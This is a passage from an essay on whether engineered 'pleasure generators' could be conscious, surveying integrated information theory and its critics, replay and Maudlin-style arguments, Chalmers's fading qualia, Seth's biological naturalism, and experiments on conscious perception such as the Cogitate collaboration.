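This rule determines how many subjects a block of tightly packed pleasure generators would contain. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of three pairs, with strong connections inside each pair and weak ones between them. Each pair forms a separate conscious system. If the connections between the pairs were strong enough, a larger set could have the highest φ, and the pairs would no longer be subjects. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* applies the rule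 to people who communicate so intensively that the group's phi exceeds that of its members. The group would then be conscious instead of its members.

Under integrated information theory, every part of a conscious system must both affect the rest and be affected by it, so a one-way connection couldn't merge two pleasure generators. Strong two-way connections could merge many generators, replacing their small pleasures with one experience of an unknown kind.

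The exclusion rule also determines the size of the units and the length of the time step, which affects how brief an experience could be.

### A structure that does nothing

The ring of two meets the theory's requirements even though it stays at 1, 1 forever. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a dynamically "dead" system can still have an experience, and they suggest "pure presence" as an example of what that experience might be like. The theory doesn't require anything outside the system to receive its state, so the lack of consumer systems, a serious problem for a bare workspace, doesn't matter here.

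Φ does depend on what the parts could do. In another published example, a network of five units has a Φ of 10.79. Switching one unit off raises Φ somewhat, because a unit that is off but working still makes a difference to the others. Fixing the same unit permanently off removes it from the conscious system and lowers Φ to 3.31, even though every unit is in the same state as when that unit was only switched off.

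According to integrated information theory, disabling an idle part changes the experience, which made the disposition reading of pleasure's role hard to believe. Supporters of the theory predict that making silent neurons in the right part of the cortex unable to fire would change what a person experiences. Researchers are testing this in experiments that also compare the theory with its rivals.

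The theory poses a problem for anyone who hopes to run hedonium as software, because systems that perform the same computation can differ in integrated information. Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits, each with three units, that count coins at a tollbooth and open the gate after the eighth. All three produce the same output and go through an equivalent cycle of eight internal states, but they are wired differently. The first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second has a Φ of 3.64. The third has a φ of 0 as a whole and splits into two smaller systems.

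If the physical wiring matters in this way, a conventional computer simulating a happy brain would not have that brain's experience. Albantakis and colleagues think it would experience nothing or almost nothing, however accurate the simulation. Shulman's efficient computers and the digital minds of Bostrom's AI would then contain hardly any pleasure. To create pleasure, an engineer would have to build the causal pattern into the hardware.

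Nobody can yet check whether a physical device meets the theory's requirements. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, is not well defined for real physical systems and has never been computed for one. The calculation assumes separate units that change in separate steps, while fundamental physics describes continuous fields. A real latch also consists of transistors, and the theory requires a search through every possible way of grouping its matter into units. The value of 2 ibits was calculated from a diagram of a latch, so the physical latch might have different borders and a different experience.

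### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's reply

A system can be highly integrated without resembling a mind. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson describes a system that stores a list of numbers and replaces them with weighted sums. He chooses the weights so that, however the system is divided, large groups of outputs depend heavily on large groups of inputs. Error-correcting codes for CDs and DVDs use similar arithmetic. Under the version of phi that Aaronson used, the system's phi is half the information it can hold. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, its phi would exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain.

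He also anticipates two ways to avoid this result. A real circuit couldn't connect every gate to billions of others, but suitable networks with only three connections per gate have much the same effect. If the theory requires feedback, the engineer can feed each list of results back in as the next input. The formulas have since changed, so his exact figures don't apply to the current version, but his objection still does because Φ still depends on wiring and not on whether the system does anything intelligent.

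Tononi accepted the conclusion and, according to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Aaronson estimates that the phi of a grid with n gates is about √n, so a large enough grid could have a higher phi than any brain, while the phi of a single line of gates would stay near zero. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021), a critique of the theory, says it would also count electrical power grids, gene-regulation networks and some circuit boards as conscious.

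Tononi argues that science often overturns common sense, as it did when people learned that the Earth orbits the Sun. Aaronson replies that clear cases help determine what a word means. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, it isn't measuring temperature. He thinks a measure has failed in the same way if it ranks a grid of gates as more conscious than a person.

Tononi also cites the cerebellum as evidence for the theory. It has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum consists of modules with few connections between them. Aaronson objects that the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that nobody notices. Tononi could dismiss that idea as implausible, but that would let critics dismiss the conscious grid on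 the same grounds.

Tononi can answer part of this without relying on intuition, because patients' reports are evidence that the cerebellum contributes little to the patients' own consciousness, as the theory predicts. But these reports are not evidence that integration would be enough for consciousness in a grid.

The same limitation applies to the best-known experiments inspired by the theory. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it is simpler and stays local. Barrett and colleagues regard this as support for a link between integration and consciousness, but note that measuring the response gives only a proxy for Φ, and that the results also fit weaker versions of the theory and arguably global workspace theory. The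 grid example depends on the strong version, which identifies consciousness with integrated information in any system.

### What the grid would feel

Tononi argues that the grid's experience would be spatial, like the experience of looking at a blank wall. Someone who stares at a blank wall is aware of countless places, some left or right of others, some near and some far. Tononi thinks this structure has to come from causal relations in the brain, and that a grid has relations of the same form.

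Later work made the idea more precise. In a grid where neighbouring units influence each other, any connected patch forms a whole, because dividing it means cutting at least one connection, but two separate patches don't form a whole together. The connected patches contain and overlap one another as the regions of a visual scene do. On this account, a grid would have an experience of extended space.

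Aaronson answers that seeing a wall gives us no reason to think the wall has experiences. We also see places in a definite order when we look at a rope, yet the theory implies that a line of gates has no experience. Even if Tononi is right, an enormous grid would experience an enormous blank expanse, and nothing in this account makes that experience pleasant.

The theory ties the quality of an experience to the shape of its causal structure, and its quantity to the total Φ. A pain and a pleasure could therefore have the same Φ. Barrett and colleagues also argue that the theory's supporters need not measure the level of consciousness with a single number, and they suggest replacing Φ with several measures. Either way, someone who maximised integration hoping to make hedonium might create a vast neutral experience or a vast agony.

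Albantakis and colleagues list affect, along with the sense of self and the flow of time, among the properties that an experience can lack, because people can conceive of experiences without any mood and sometimes reach them through meditation or drugs. A system can therefore be conscious without feeling good or bad. They also hold that every property an experience has must correspond to some property of its causal structure. If the theory is true, pleasant experiences must share a structural feature that neutral and unpleasant ones lack.

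They don't identify that feature. They have given an account of space and are still working on time and objects. Barrett and colleagues mention attempts to explain colour and hierarchies of concepts. None of this work explains valence, and the method that worked for space may not transfer easily. A visual scene has regions that contain and border one another, so researchers can look for that pattern in a network. The pleasantness of a warm bath has a degree and a direction, but it is hard to say what its parts are.

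The theory suggests that an engineer couldn't make a state pleasant by deciding that 1 stands for pleasure. In the ring of two, the states 1, 1 and 0, 0 have equivalent causal structures, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one into the other. The two states would therefore presumably feel the same.

### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argues that no experiment could support the theory's distinction between loops and chains. Suppose a robot sees a coloured light and names the colour a second later. A loop of artificial neurons could hold the colour for that second, or a long chain could pass the signal along and deliver it when the second is up. The chain needs more neurons, but the robot behaves the same way with either.

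This works very generally. Both recurrent and feedforward networks can approximate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes. In outline, the argument is:

1. Scientists study consciousness through reports and other measurable responses.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same responses to the same inputs.
3. No experiment that relies on these responses can distinguish the two networks.
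4. Brain activity can't settle the matter independently, because how it relates to consciousness is what scientists are trying to find out.

Suppose two robots answer every question identically, but one has a phi of zero. If that robot's reports are good evidence of experience, integrated information theory is false. If they aren't, only someone who already accepts the theory has a reason to treat the robots differently. A network could also behave like a sleeping person while having a phi as high as its builder liked. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or unscientific, and they say the same of Lamme's recurrence theory.

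Albantakis and colleagues accept that the two robots could behave identically. They hold that consciousness is "about being, not doing", so a feedforward machine could imitate a conscious person perfectly and feel nothing. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't answer the charge of circularity.

In a better reply, Albantakis argues that theories of consciousness can be validated only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. These adults all have brains with many feedback loops. Researchers can test the theory on them, for example by comparing waking with dreamless sleep, and then extend the best explanation to robots. Astronomers similarly use physics tested on Earth to work out the temperature at the centre of the Sun.

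Several theories may explain the human results equally well but imply different conclusions about robots. Astronomers can test rival theories of the Sun's interior against what comes out of it, but the two robots produce the same outputs. Albantakis defends testing the theory on people but offers no way to check its extension to machines.

A defender can add that the argument counts against more theories than Doerig and colleagues intended. They contrast causal structure theories with those that explain consciousness by functions, such as access to a workspace. But a feedforward network, or a giant table of stored responses, could also imitate a person without having a workspace. A workspace theorist who denies that the table is conscious is also relying on what happens between input and output. The alternative is to say that only the responses matter, but few people would accept that a table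 of answers feels pleasure because it describes pleasure convincingly.

The problem is worse for a pleasure generator because it has no outputs, so its behaviour doesn't distinguish it from a brick or from another generator.

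## Recordings, simulations and non-living material

A generator that stays in one perfect state resembles a recording. Suppose an engineer recorded the brain activity of a woman enjoying a peach, chose the most pleasant half-second and played it back on a loop. The loop would reproduce the pattern of activity in her brain, but no part of the pattern would be responding to any other part. If experience depends only on the pattern, the loop would feel pleasure. It might feel nothing if experience also depends on what produces the pattern, what the system would do in other circumstances, or what the system is made of.

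### Replaying a brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, develop this idea from a story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a device records every spike, or electrical pulse, that her neurons fire. The experimenters then do three things:

1. They replay the recording. An electrode in each neuron makes it fire exactly as before and overrides every other influence on it. The woman presses the button again, because the neurons that control her finger are firing too.
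2. They block all the synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence each other. The firing doesn't change, since the synapses had no effect on it during the replay anyway.
3. They cut out the visual cortex and move it away from the rest of the brain, then keep dividing the tissue until single neurons lie scattered about, each still firing on schedule.

Researchers have replayed a recorded spike in a single squid neuron, and the next neuron responded almost exactly as it had to the original. Nobody knows whether it will ever be possible to replay the activity of a whole brain this way.

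If spikes alone cause experience, the woman should see green throughout, even after her cells have been separated. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say when the experience stops. Integrated information theory requires the neurons to affect one another, so on that theory it stops as soon as the replay begins. Someone who thinks chemical processes at the synapses contribute to experience could say it stops when the experimenters block those processes. On theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, it could last until the surgery changes the field.

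Gidon and colleagues think that several other theories, including Lamme's recurrence theory, global workspace theory and higher-order theories, give no clear reason for the experience to stop at all. Feedback, ignition and higher-order processing all involve patterns of firing, and the electrodes can reproduce any pattern. But global workspace theory, at least, does seem to give a reason. Most versions require that other systems be able to use the broadcast content, and during the replay no system can use anything, because every neuron fires as recorded whatever the others do.

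A comparison with other organs makes it seem more plausible that the replay would produce experience. If experimenters replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would still pump blood, although its cells no longer influenced each other. A replayed stomach would digest food. Gidon and colleagues ask why the brain should be different. One answer is that the replay preserves each organ's effects on things outside it, so the heart pumps blood and the woman's brain makes her finger press the button, but her experience may depend on how the parts of her brain are related.

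Another reason to doubt that the pattern of firing is enough is that the same pattern would already exist across the brains of unrelated people. Suppose a generator contains a hundred neurons, and its pleasant pattern lasts 20 milliseconds, divided into ten steps. In each step a neuron either fires or doesn't, so it has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences. For each sequence in the pattern, some neuron among the billions of people alive is almost certainly producing it right now. If neither distance nor connections matter, those neurons together form the pattern. It would therefore exist many times over, and so would the patterns for agony. Requiring the neurons to affect one another avoids this result, but it also means that the engineer's looped recording feels nothing.

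### Maudlin's lazy machine

Many philosophers and computer scientists would say that the replay fails because it no longer runs the brain's program. A program specifies what a system does in every situation it could meet. In the working brain, neuron B would have stayed silent if neuron A had not fired, whereas in the replay B fires regardless. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, accepts that this answers Zuboff, but he argues that it leads to a worse problem. He begins with three claims:

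- **Sufficiency:** for any experience, there is some program such that any machine running it on the right data has that experience.
- **Necessity:** a system can have the experience only if it is carrying out some non-trivial computation.
- **Supervenience:** two systems with exactly the same physical activity during a period have the same experience during it. An inert object that never interacts with a system therefore makes no difference.

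Maudlin argues that these claims can't all be true. He imagines a clockwork computer, Klara, whose program produces an experience such as a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each storing a 1 if full and a 0 if empty. The machine moves among the troughs, checks them, and fills or drains them according to its program.

He then designs a second machine, Olympia, that does as little as possible. He arranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them during the toothache, with pipes linking duplicates of any trough she visits twice. A mechanical arm moves once along the row, making the same changes Klara would have made. So far Olympia is only a recording, because the arm never checks the water and would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained. The necessity claim therefore implies that Olympia feels nothing.

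To give Olympia the missing responses, Maudlin attaches a float to each trough and connects the float by a chain to a separate copy of Klara. A block of wood between its gears holds each copy still, in the state Klara would have reached at that trough. If a trough had the wrong contents, its float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over from the arm. Olympia now responds correctly to any data, so she is running Klara's program, and by the sufficiency claim she has a toothache.

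But on the actual run every trough has the right contents, so the floats stay where they are, the chains hang slack and no copy of Klara moves. Olympia's physical activity is the same with or without the copies, so by the supervenience claim her experience must be the same too. The three claims therefore contradict each other.

Smaller changes make the problem clearer. A thin piece of metal hung between the gears of each idle copy, without touching them, would jam the copy if anything released it. Olympia would then no longer be running the program, so her toothache should vanish. Similarly, if the chains slowly rusted, the toothache should end at the moment they became too weak to pull out the blocks, although nothing had happened to the moving arm.

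### A generator that follows one path

A pleasure generator is an extreme case of Olympia. It has no inputs, and if it works as intended it never leaves its best state. The two-unit latch that stays at 1, 1 uses only one of the four rows in its transition table. An engineer could save effort by fixing both units permanently at 1. On a computational theory, the latch at least runs a small program and the fixed units don't, although both devices would stay in the same state forever.

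With a more complex program, the unused part could be far larger than the part that runs. The unused part would need little or no energy, so it would hardly affect the pleasure per joule that Shulman wanted to maximise. But it could account for nearly all the mass, which would greatly reduce the pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom's AI would save energy by replacing frequent computations with stored results, but this might turn a computation into a recording.

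The most direct computationalist reply is to accept that idle machinery matters. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* describes the arm as lacking "counterfactual sensitivity", the ability to respond correctly to arbitrary inputs, which the copies of Klara restore. On this reply, supervenience is false because experience depends on a system's capacities as well as its activity.

Maudlin answers by applying the same reply to people. Suppose scientists record every spike in someone's brain on two occasions and the recordings match perfectly. They would naturally infer that the person had the same experience twice. But if a synapse that played no part on either occasion had broken in between, the computationalist would have to allow that the second experience was different or absent. Changing a system's capacities also need not change its activity. For example, if a pinball never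 comes near a particular pin, removing that pin changes where the ball would have gone after a different shot, but not what happens on this one.

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function, which covers every input, with the actual computation that happens on one occasion. If experience depends on the actual computation, the idle copies of Klara may be irrelevant. But a computationalist who says this still has to explain why Klara's run produces a toothache and the arm's run doesn't.

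The best explanation is that experience depends on which states actually cause which, a view Maudlin himself finds much more plausible than computationalism. The water in the trough helps cause Klara's changes of state, but it plays no part in moving Olympia's arm on. On this view, Klara can have a toothache while Olympia has none, with or without the copies. Some unused possibilities still matter, since the usual test of whether the water caused Klara's next state is to ask what would have happened without it. But these possibilities involve only the parts that cause the state changes, and the engineer needn't build in any others.

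Critics of computationalism sometimes argue that any complex object, even a rock, can count as running any program. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on this claim. The argument also leaves open whether a mind could be made of silicon or water pipes. Maudlin doesn't rule out that Klara, who is clockwork, could feel pain.

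### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that a system's material makes no difference to its qualia, the felt qualities of experience, as long as its organisation stays the same. He uses "organisation" to mean the system's components, their possible states, and the rules by which each component's state depends on the earlier states of the others and on any inputs.

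Suppose that a robot with the same organisation as a person has no experience because it consists of silicon chips. Surgeons could then turn the person into such a robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did. At some point, the experience would have to disappear. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, would end a whole field of experience, and Chalmers thinks that laws of nature don't work like that.

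The alternative is that the experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, because his organisation hasn't changed, but he sees only a pale pink and feels only a very mild twinge. Chalmers finds it so implausible that a rational, attentive person could be wrong about everything he feels that he concludes that the experience wouldn't fade and that the robot is conscious.

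This doesn't establish that the robot's experiences would be the same as the person's. To argue that they would be, Chalmers imagines a silicon copy of one part of the brain, with a switch that puts either the copy or the original neurons in control. If the material affected what an experience is like, flipping the switch could change the person's experience of red into one of blue and back. She would never notice, because her organisation would stay the same, and so would everything she says and judges.

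The same argument works for valence. If the switch controlled the circuits responsible for enjoyment, the taste of a peach might go from delicious to disgusting and back while the woman kept eating and saying how good it was. Most people would find this even harder to believe than a hidden change of colour.

John Searle, who thinks the material matters, describes the replacement differently. As chips replace more of his neurons, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips produced the patient's new belief that he is going blind.

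Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, has a better objection. The chips send the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as the neurons did. If the systems that people use to examine their experience receive the same signals, it isn't absurd for them to miss a real change. Anyone who doubts that the robot is conscious also already thinks that a rational system can sincerely describe experiences it doesn't have. Chalmers answers that there is nobody in the robot to be mistaken, whereas Joe is conscious. But if enough chips can produce false reports, it is unclear why fewer chips should produce accurate ones.

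Real neurons may also be impossible to replace with chips. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, takes an example from Rosa Cao. Many neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which ties a neuron's signals to its metabolism. Chalmers can reply that a chip that can't do what a neuron does hasn't preserved the organisation, so its failure is no evidence against his principle. But this reply makes the principle less useful to an engineer, because, as Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation.

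The gradual replacement argument has another gap when applied to pleasure generators. It assumes that rational subjects know roughly what they feel, but a generator makes no judgements. Chalmers also requires a copy to match the original in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. A generator has no behaviour, so this standard can't be used to decide how detailed the copy must be. At most, gradual replacement shows that a complete silicon person could enjoy a peach. An engineer would still have to find out which parts of that person are necessary for the enjoyment.

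### The case for living matter

Searle holds that brains produce consciousness through specific causal powers, much as stomachs digest food. A computer can simulate the digestion of a pizza without digesting any pizza, and he thinks a simulated brain would have no experience for the same reason. He never identified these powers. They might still be present in the replay of the woman's brain if they lie, for example, in how a spike travels along a nerve fibre.

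Seth's version of biological naturalism holds that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions that turn out wrong. In vision, this mainly serves to find out what is there. Predictions about the inside of the body help to regulate it. For example, a brain that predicts a normal level of blood sugar can make the prediction come true by prompting the person to eat. Seth thinks this difference explains why visual experiences are full of objects in space while emotions feel good or bad. In his view, emotions reflect how well the body is staying within the limits it needs to survive.

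Seth's second argument is that this regulation extends to individual cells. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive, by continually rebuilding its own parts and the membrane around them. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars but not itself. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, whereas Seth sees no clear point in a cell where the activity ends and the material begins.

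Biological naturalism also has an answer to one of Chalmers's arguments. He argues that if the brain's material mattered, people's experiences might be constantly changing without their noticing, because the molecules in a brain are replaced all the time. On Seth's view, this turnover is part of what keeps a neuron alive. A biological naturalist can therefore distinguish living from non-living material without having to say that experience changes whenever a molecule is replaced.

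Seth's account of valence is attractive because it explains why anything should feel good or bad. It is weaker as an argument that a machine couldn't feel, because a robot whose parts never rebuild themselves could also predict its battery level and act to keep it within limits. Seth himself thinks the claim that experience requires life is harder to defend than the claim that we can understand human experience only by remembering that we are alive. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth also accepts that life needn't be based on carbon.

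### What a living generator would cost

If life is necessary, a pleasure generator needs a boundary, a supply of fuel, a way to remove waste and the machinery to rebuild its parts. It has to keep all of this running for as long as the pleasure lasts, so it can't settle into an unchanging state. Hedonium would therefore be more like a tissue culture than the uniform substance LessWrong defines. An engineer would have to grow every generator, because copying software would create no pleasure.

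The energy requirement might be lower than this suggests. Seth notes that brains are very efficient, while digital computers use energy to correct errors so that every 1 stays a 1. The greater demand may come from the parts that the engineer can't remove. Seth doesn't say which living things are conscious, but he suggests that experience brings together signals from the body and its surroundings to guide actions that matter for survival. A generator that did this would need senses, a body and something to do.

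Functionalists deny that experience requires living material. A reply in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* is that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, because simulating a computation is a way of carrying it out. Whether a simulated brain feels pleasure therefore depends on whether pleasure is a form of computation, like addition, or something a simulation doesn't reproduce, like rain. Seth agrees that a simulation would be enough if consciousness were a form of computation, but neither comparison shows whether it is.

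A functionalist can also treat self-maintenance as a kind of organisation. If a cell matters because its parts keep rebuilding each other, a machine whose parts did the same would qualify. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how much biological detail an engineer has to copy. But if metabolism matters because of its chemistry, copying the organisation would not be enough.

### What each position requires

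The positions disagree about the replay and the silicon copy, and they give an engineer different instructions:

| Experience depends on | Replay in living neurons | Chip-for-neuron copy of a brain | What a generator must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| the pattern of spikes | continues | unclear | neurons that fire on schedule, connected or not |
| organisation (Chalmers) | not guaranteed, since the neurons no longer affect each other | conscious | parts that depend on each other as they do in a pleased brain, in any material |
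| unused capacities (computationalism) | stops | conscious | a complete program, with machinery for states that never occur |
| active causal structure (Maudlin's preferred alternative) | stops | possibly conscious | parts whose states really cause one another, with no idle machinery |
| living matter (Seth) | might continue, since the cells are alive | not conscious | something that maintains and rebuilds itself |

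Integrated information theory combines two of these requirements, because its causal structure includes what idle parts could do. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (*From cacophony to hierarchy*, 2026) treat requirements about material as extra conditions on how a system realises its organisation, so someone could also require both the right organisation and living cells. Meeting every requirement in the table would take living tissue with working connections and its unused capacities intact, which is close to a piece of an animal's brain.

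## Experiments that compare conscious and unconscious perception in people

People can say what they experience, so researchers can look for the brain activity that accompanies experience without first settling which theory of consciousness is right. In the usual approach, called the contrastive method, experimenters present a stimulus that people notice only some of the time, then compare brain activity between trials when people report it and trials when they don't. If the stimulus is the same on both kinds of trial, any difference in brain activity may be related to being conscious of it.

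### A digit that people sometimes see

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, showed twelve adults a digit for 16 milliseconds. Four letters then appeared around the same spot for a quarter of a second. Psychologists call this masking, because the letters can stop people from seeing the digit even though it has already gone. The letters started after a delay that varied from 16 to 100 milliseconds, measured from the start of the digit. After each trial, the participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, guessing if necessary. They then moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". Meanwhile, 128 electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity.

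Most ratings fell near one end of the scale or the other, so the experimenters could sort the trials into "seen" and "not seen". The proportion of seen trials rose steeply between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds, participants saw the digit on some trials and missed it on others, although the display was the same. Nine participants had enough trials of both kinds to compare.

For about 270 milliseconds after the digit appeared, the recordings from the two kinds of trial were nearly identical. Seen digits then produced a larger positive voltage, known as the P3 wave. Its source, estimated with a model, was a network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas on both sides of the brain. The P3 was also the only wave that grew as the visibility ratings did, with a sudden jump between 33 and 66 milliseconds.

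Even when participants missed the digit at the 50-millisecond delay, they compared it with 5 more accurately than chance. Missed digits also produced some late activity, a small P3, though it was weaker than for digits people saw.

### Broadcasting, monitoring or reporting

These results are close to what workspace theorists predicted. Early visual activity hardly depended on whether people saw the digit, and then activity either surged across distant areas or died away. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar pattern in ten patients with implanted electrodes who were shown briefly flashed words. Masked words produced mostly early activity, without coordination between distant areas.

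The masking result also fits higher-order theories. When someone misses the digit but judges its size correctly, her brain apparently represents the digit without her being aware of it. Higher-order theories would classify this as a first-order state without a higher-order state, and the late frontal activity on trials when she sees the digit might be the higher-order state. But the experiment can't distinguish a representation of one's own seeing from a broadcast of what one sees, because higher-order and global workspace theories both predict extra frontal activity at about the same time.

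The late wave might instead come from judging each digit's visibility and preparing to report it, since the participants knew they would have to rate every digit. Del Cul and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation, and that people might see without all of this activity in an experiment that required no report. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human brain, notes that attention, arousal and expectation just before the stimulus can also differ between seen and missed trials, so some of the difference in brain activity may be a precondition of the experience.

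### Experiments without reports

In a no-report experiment, people simply look while researchers infer what they see. The review describes three ways of doing this:

- Participants perform a task at the centre of a screen and fail to notice shapes elsewhere. The experimenters then tell them about the shapes and run the same task again. The shapes still don't matter to the task, but now people see them.
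- Involuntary eye movements or changes in the pupil indicate which stimulus someone is seeing. For example, if each eye receives a different moving pattern, people usually see one pattern at a time, and their eyes tend to follow the one they see.
- The experimenters vary the strength of a stimulus from too weak to notice to easily noticeable, and assume that people are more likely to perceive the stronger ones. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, used this approach to look for a signature that does not depend on report.

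If a difference in brain activity between seen and unseen stimuli disappears when participants don't have to report what they saw, researchers usually conclude that reporting caused it. This can be a mistake, because scalp recordings and brain scans may miss a small or brief effect. Participants who press no button may also still think "there's the face again", so removing the report does not remove every judgement about the experience.

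No-report experiments also depend on reports that researchers collected earlier. Researchers know that a certain eye movement goes with seeing the leftward pattern because people have said what they saw while making it, and they know which sounds or pictures are too weak to notice because people have said they didn't notice them. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* states the general rule that, in healthy people, researchers verify a neural marker of consciousness either through a verbal report or through a bodily indicator that reports have already verified. A no-report experiment can therefore separate seeing from pressing a button, but it can't identify experience in a creature whose signals nobody has compared with a report.

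### The Cogitate collaboration

Researchers usually test their own theory with methods they chose themselves. To avoid this, the Cogitate collaboration had supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory agree on an experiment before anyone knew the results. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data.

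Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the results from 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Everyone watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each turned in one of three directions and lasting 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants looked out for two particular targets. Many of the other pictures had nothing to do with the task, but all of them were easy to see, so this was not a contrast between seen and unseen stimuli. The two theories disagreed about three things:

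| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | The prefrontal cortex carries it | The posterior cortex carries it best, and prefrontal data add nothing | Both areas carried category, but only the posterior cortex reliably carried orientation |
| What happens while a picture stays on? | The prefrontal cortex responds when it appears and again when it vanishes | Posterior activity lasts as long as the picture | The second prefrontal response was missing, and some posterior sites stayed active |
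| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the experience lasts | Sustained synchrony was missing, and brief prefrontal links appeared on some measures only |

In the patients with electrodes, a computer program could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using posterior activity and about 70% using prefrontal activity, where guessing would give 50%. But the prefrontal recordings showed no sign of which individual face or object a person was looking at, or which way a face was turned, though people presumably saw both. Defenders of Dehaene's theory therefore have to explain how the workspace broadcasts details that researchers can't find in one of its main centres.

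The missing response when the picture disappears is a bigger problem for workspace theory. When a blank screen replaces a face, the viewer's experience changes, so the workspace should update. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. A wider search found one electrode that responded both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, but earlier than the theory predicted.

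Integrated information theory's prediction about duration did better, though only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face remained on the screen. The sustained synchrony the theory predicted did not appear.

Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace...’* that clearly visible pictures did trigger a prefrontal response at about the right time, regardless of how long the picture lasted or whether it mattered to the task. They also argued that the experiment could not test their central claim, which concerns the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because it included no unseen stimuli. This is fair, but it doesn't explain the missing response when the picture vanished.

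Supporters of integrated information theory replied that only 12 electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the recordings could easily have missed the synchrony, which might also occur at a different frequency. They took the remaining results as evidence that the posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness. That conclusion is too strong. Every participant also had a working prefrontal cortex, so failing to find a detail of the experience there doesn't show that the posterior cortex could produce the experience alone. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

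The results also bear on whether the higher-order states in higher-order theories are descriptions or pointers. Ferrante and colleagues say that the missing details challenge theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of an experience. The missing details are less of a problem for theories on which the prefrontal cortex only makes content elsewhere conscious. If the higher-order state is in the prefrontal cortex, it looks more like a pointer than Brown's full description.

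These results don't show whether broadcasting or integration would be enough for consciousness in another material. Ferrante and colleagues tested each theory's predictions about where and when activity occurs in the human brain, because the mathematical and computational ideas behind the theories are hard to test directly. Supporters of either theory could move its mechanism to a different part of the brain and keep the core of the theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a critique written after the results came out, accordingly blames the measurements more than the theories.

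### From one person's states to other systems

Researchers cannot sort a pleasure generator's trials into conscious and unconscious ones, because it makes no reports and nobody has matched any of its other signals to reports. It is also always in the same state, so it has no unconscious trials to compare with conscious ones. Comparing the machine switched on with the machine switched off would show only what it does when it runs. It also has no P3 wave or posterior cortex, unless it is built from human tissue.

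A researcher might hope to learn what consciousness is from people and then look for the same thing in the generator. The argument would go like this:

1. In people, feature M is present when they are conscious of something and absent when they are not.
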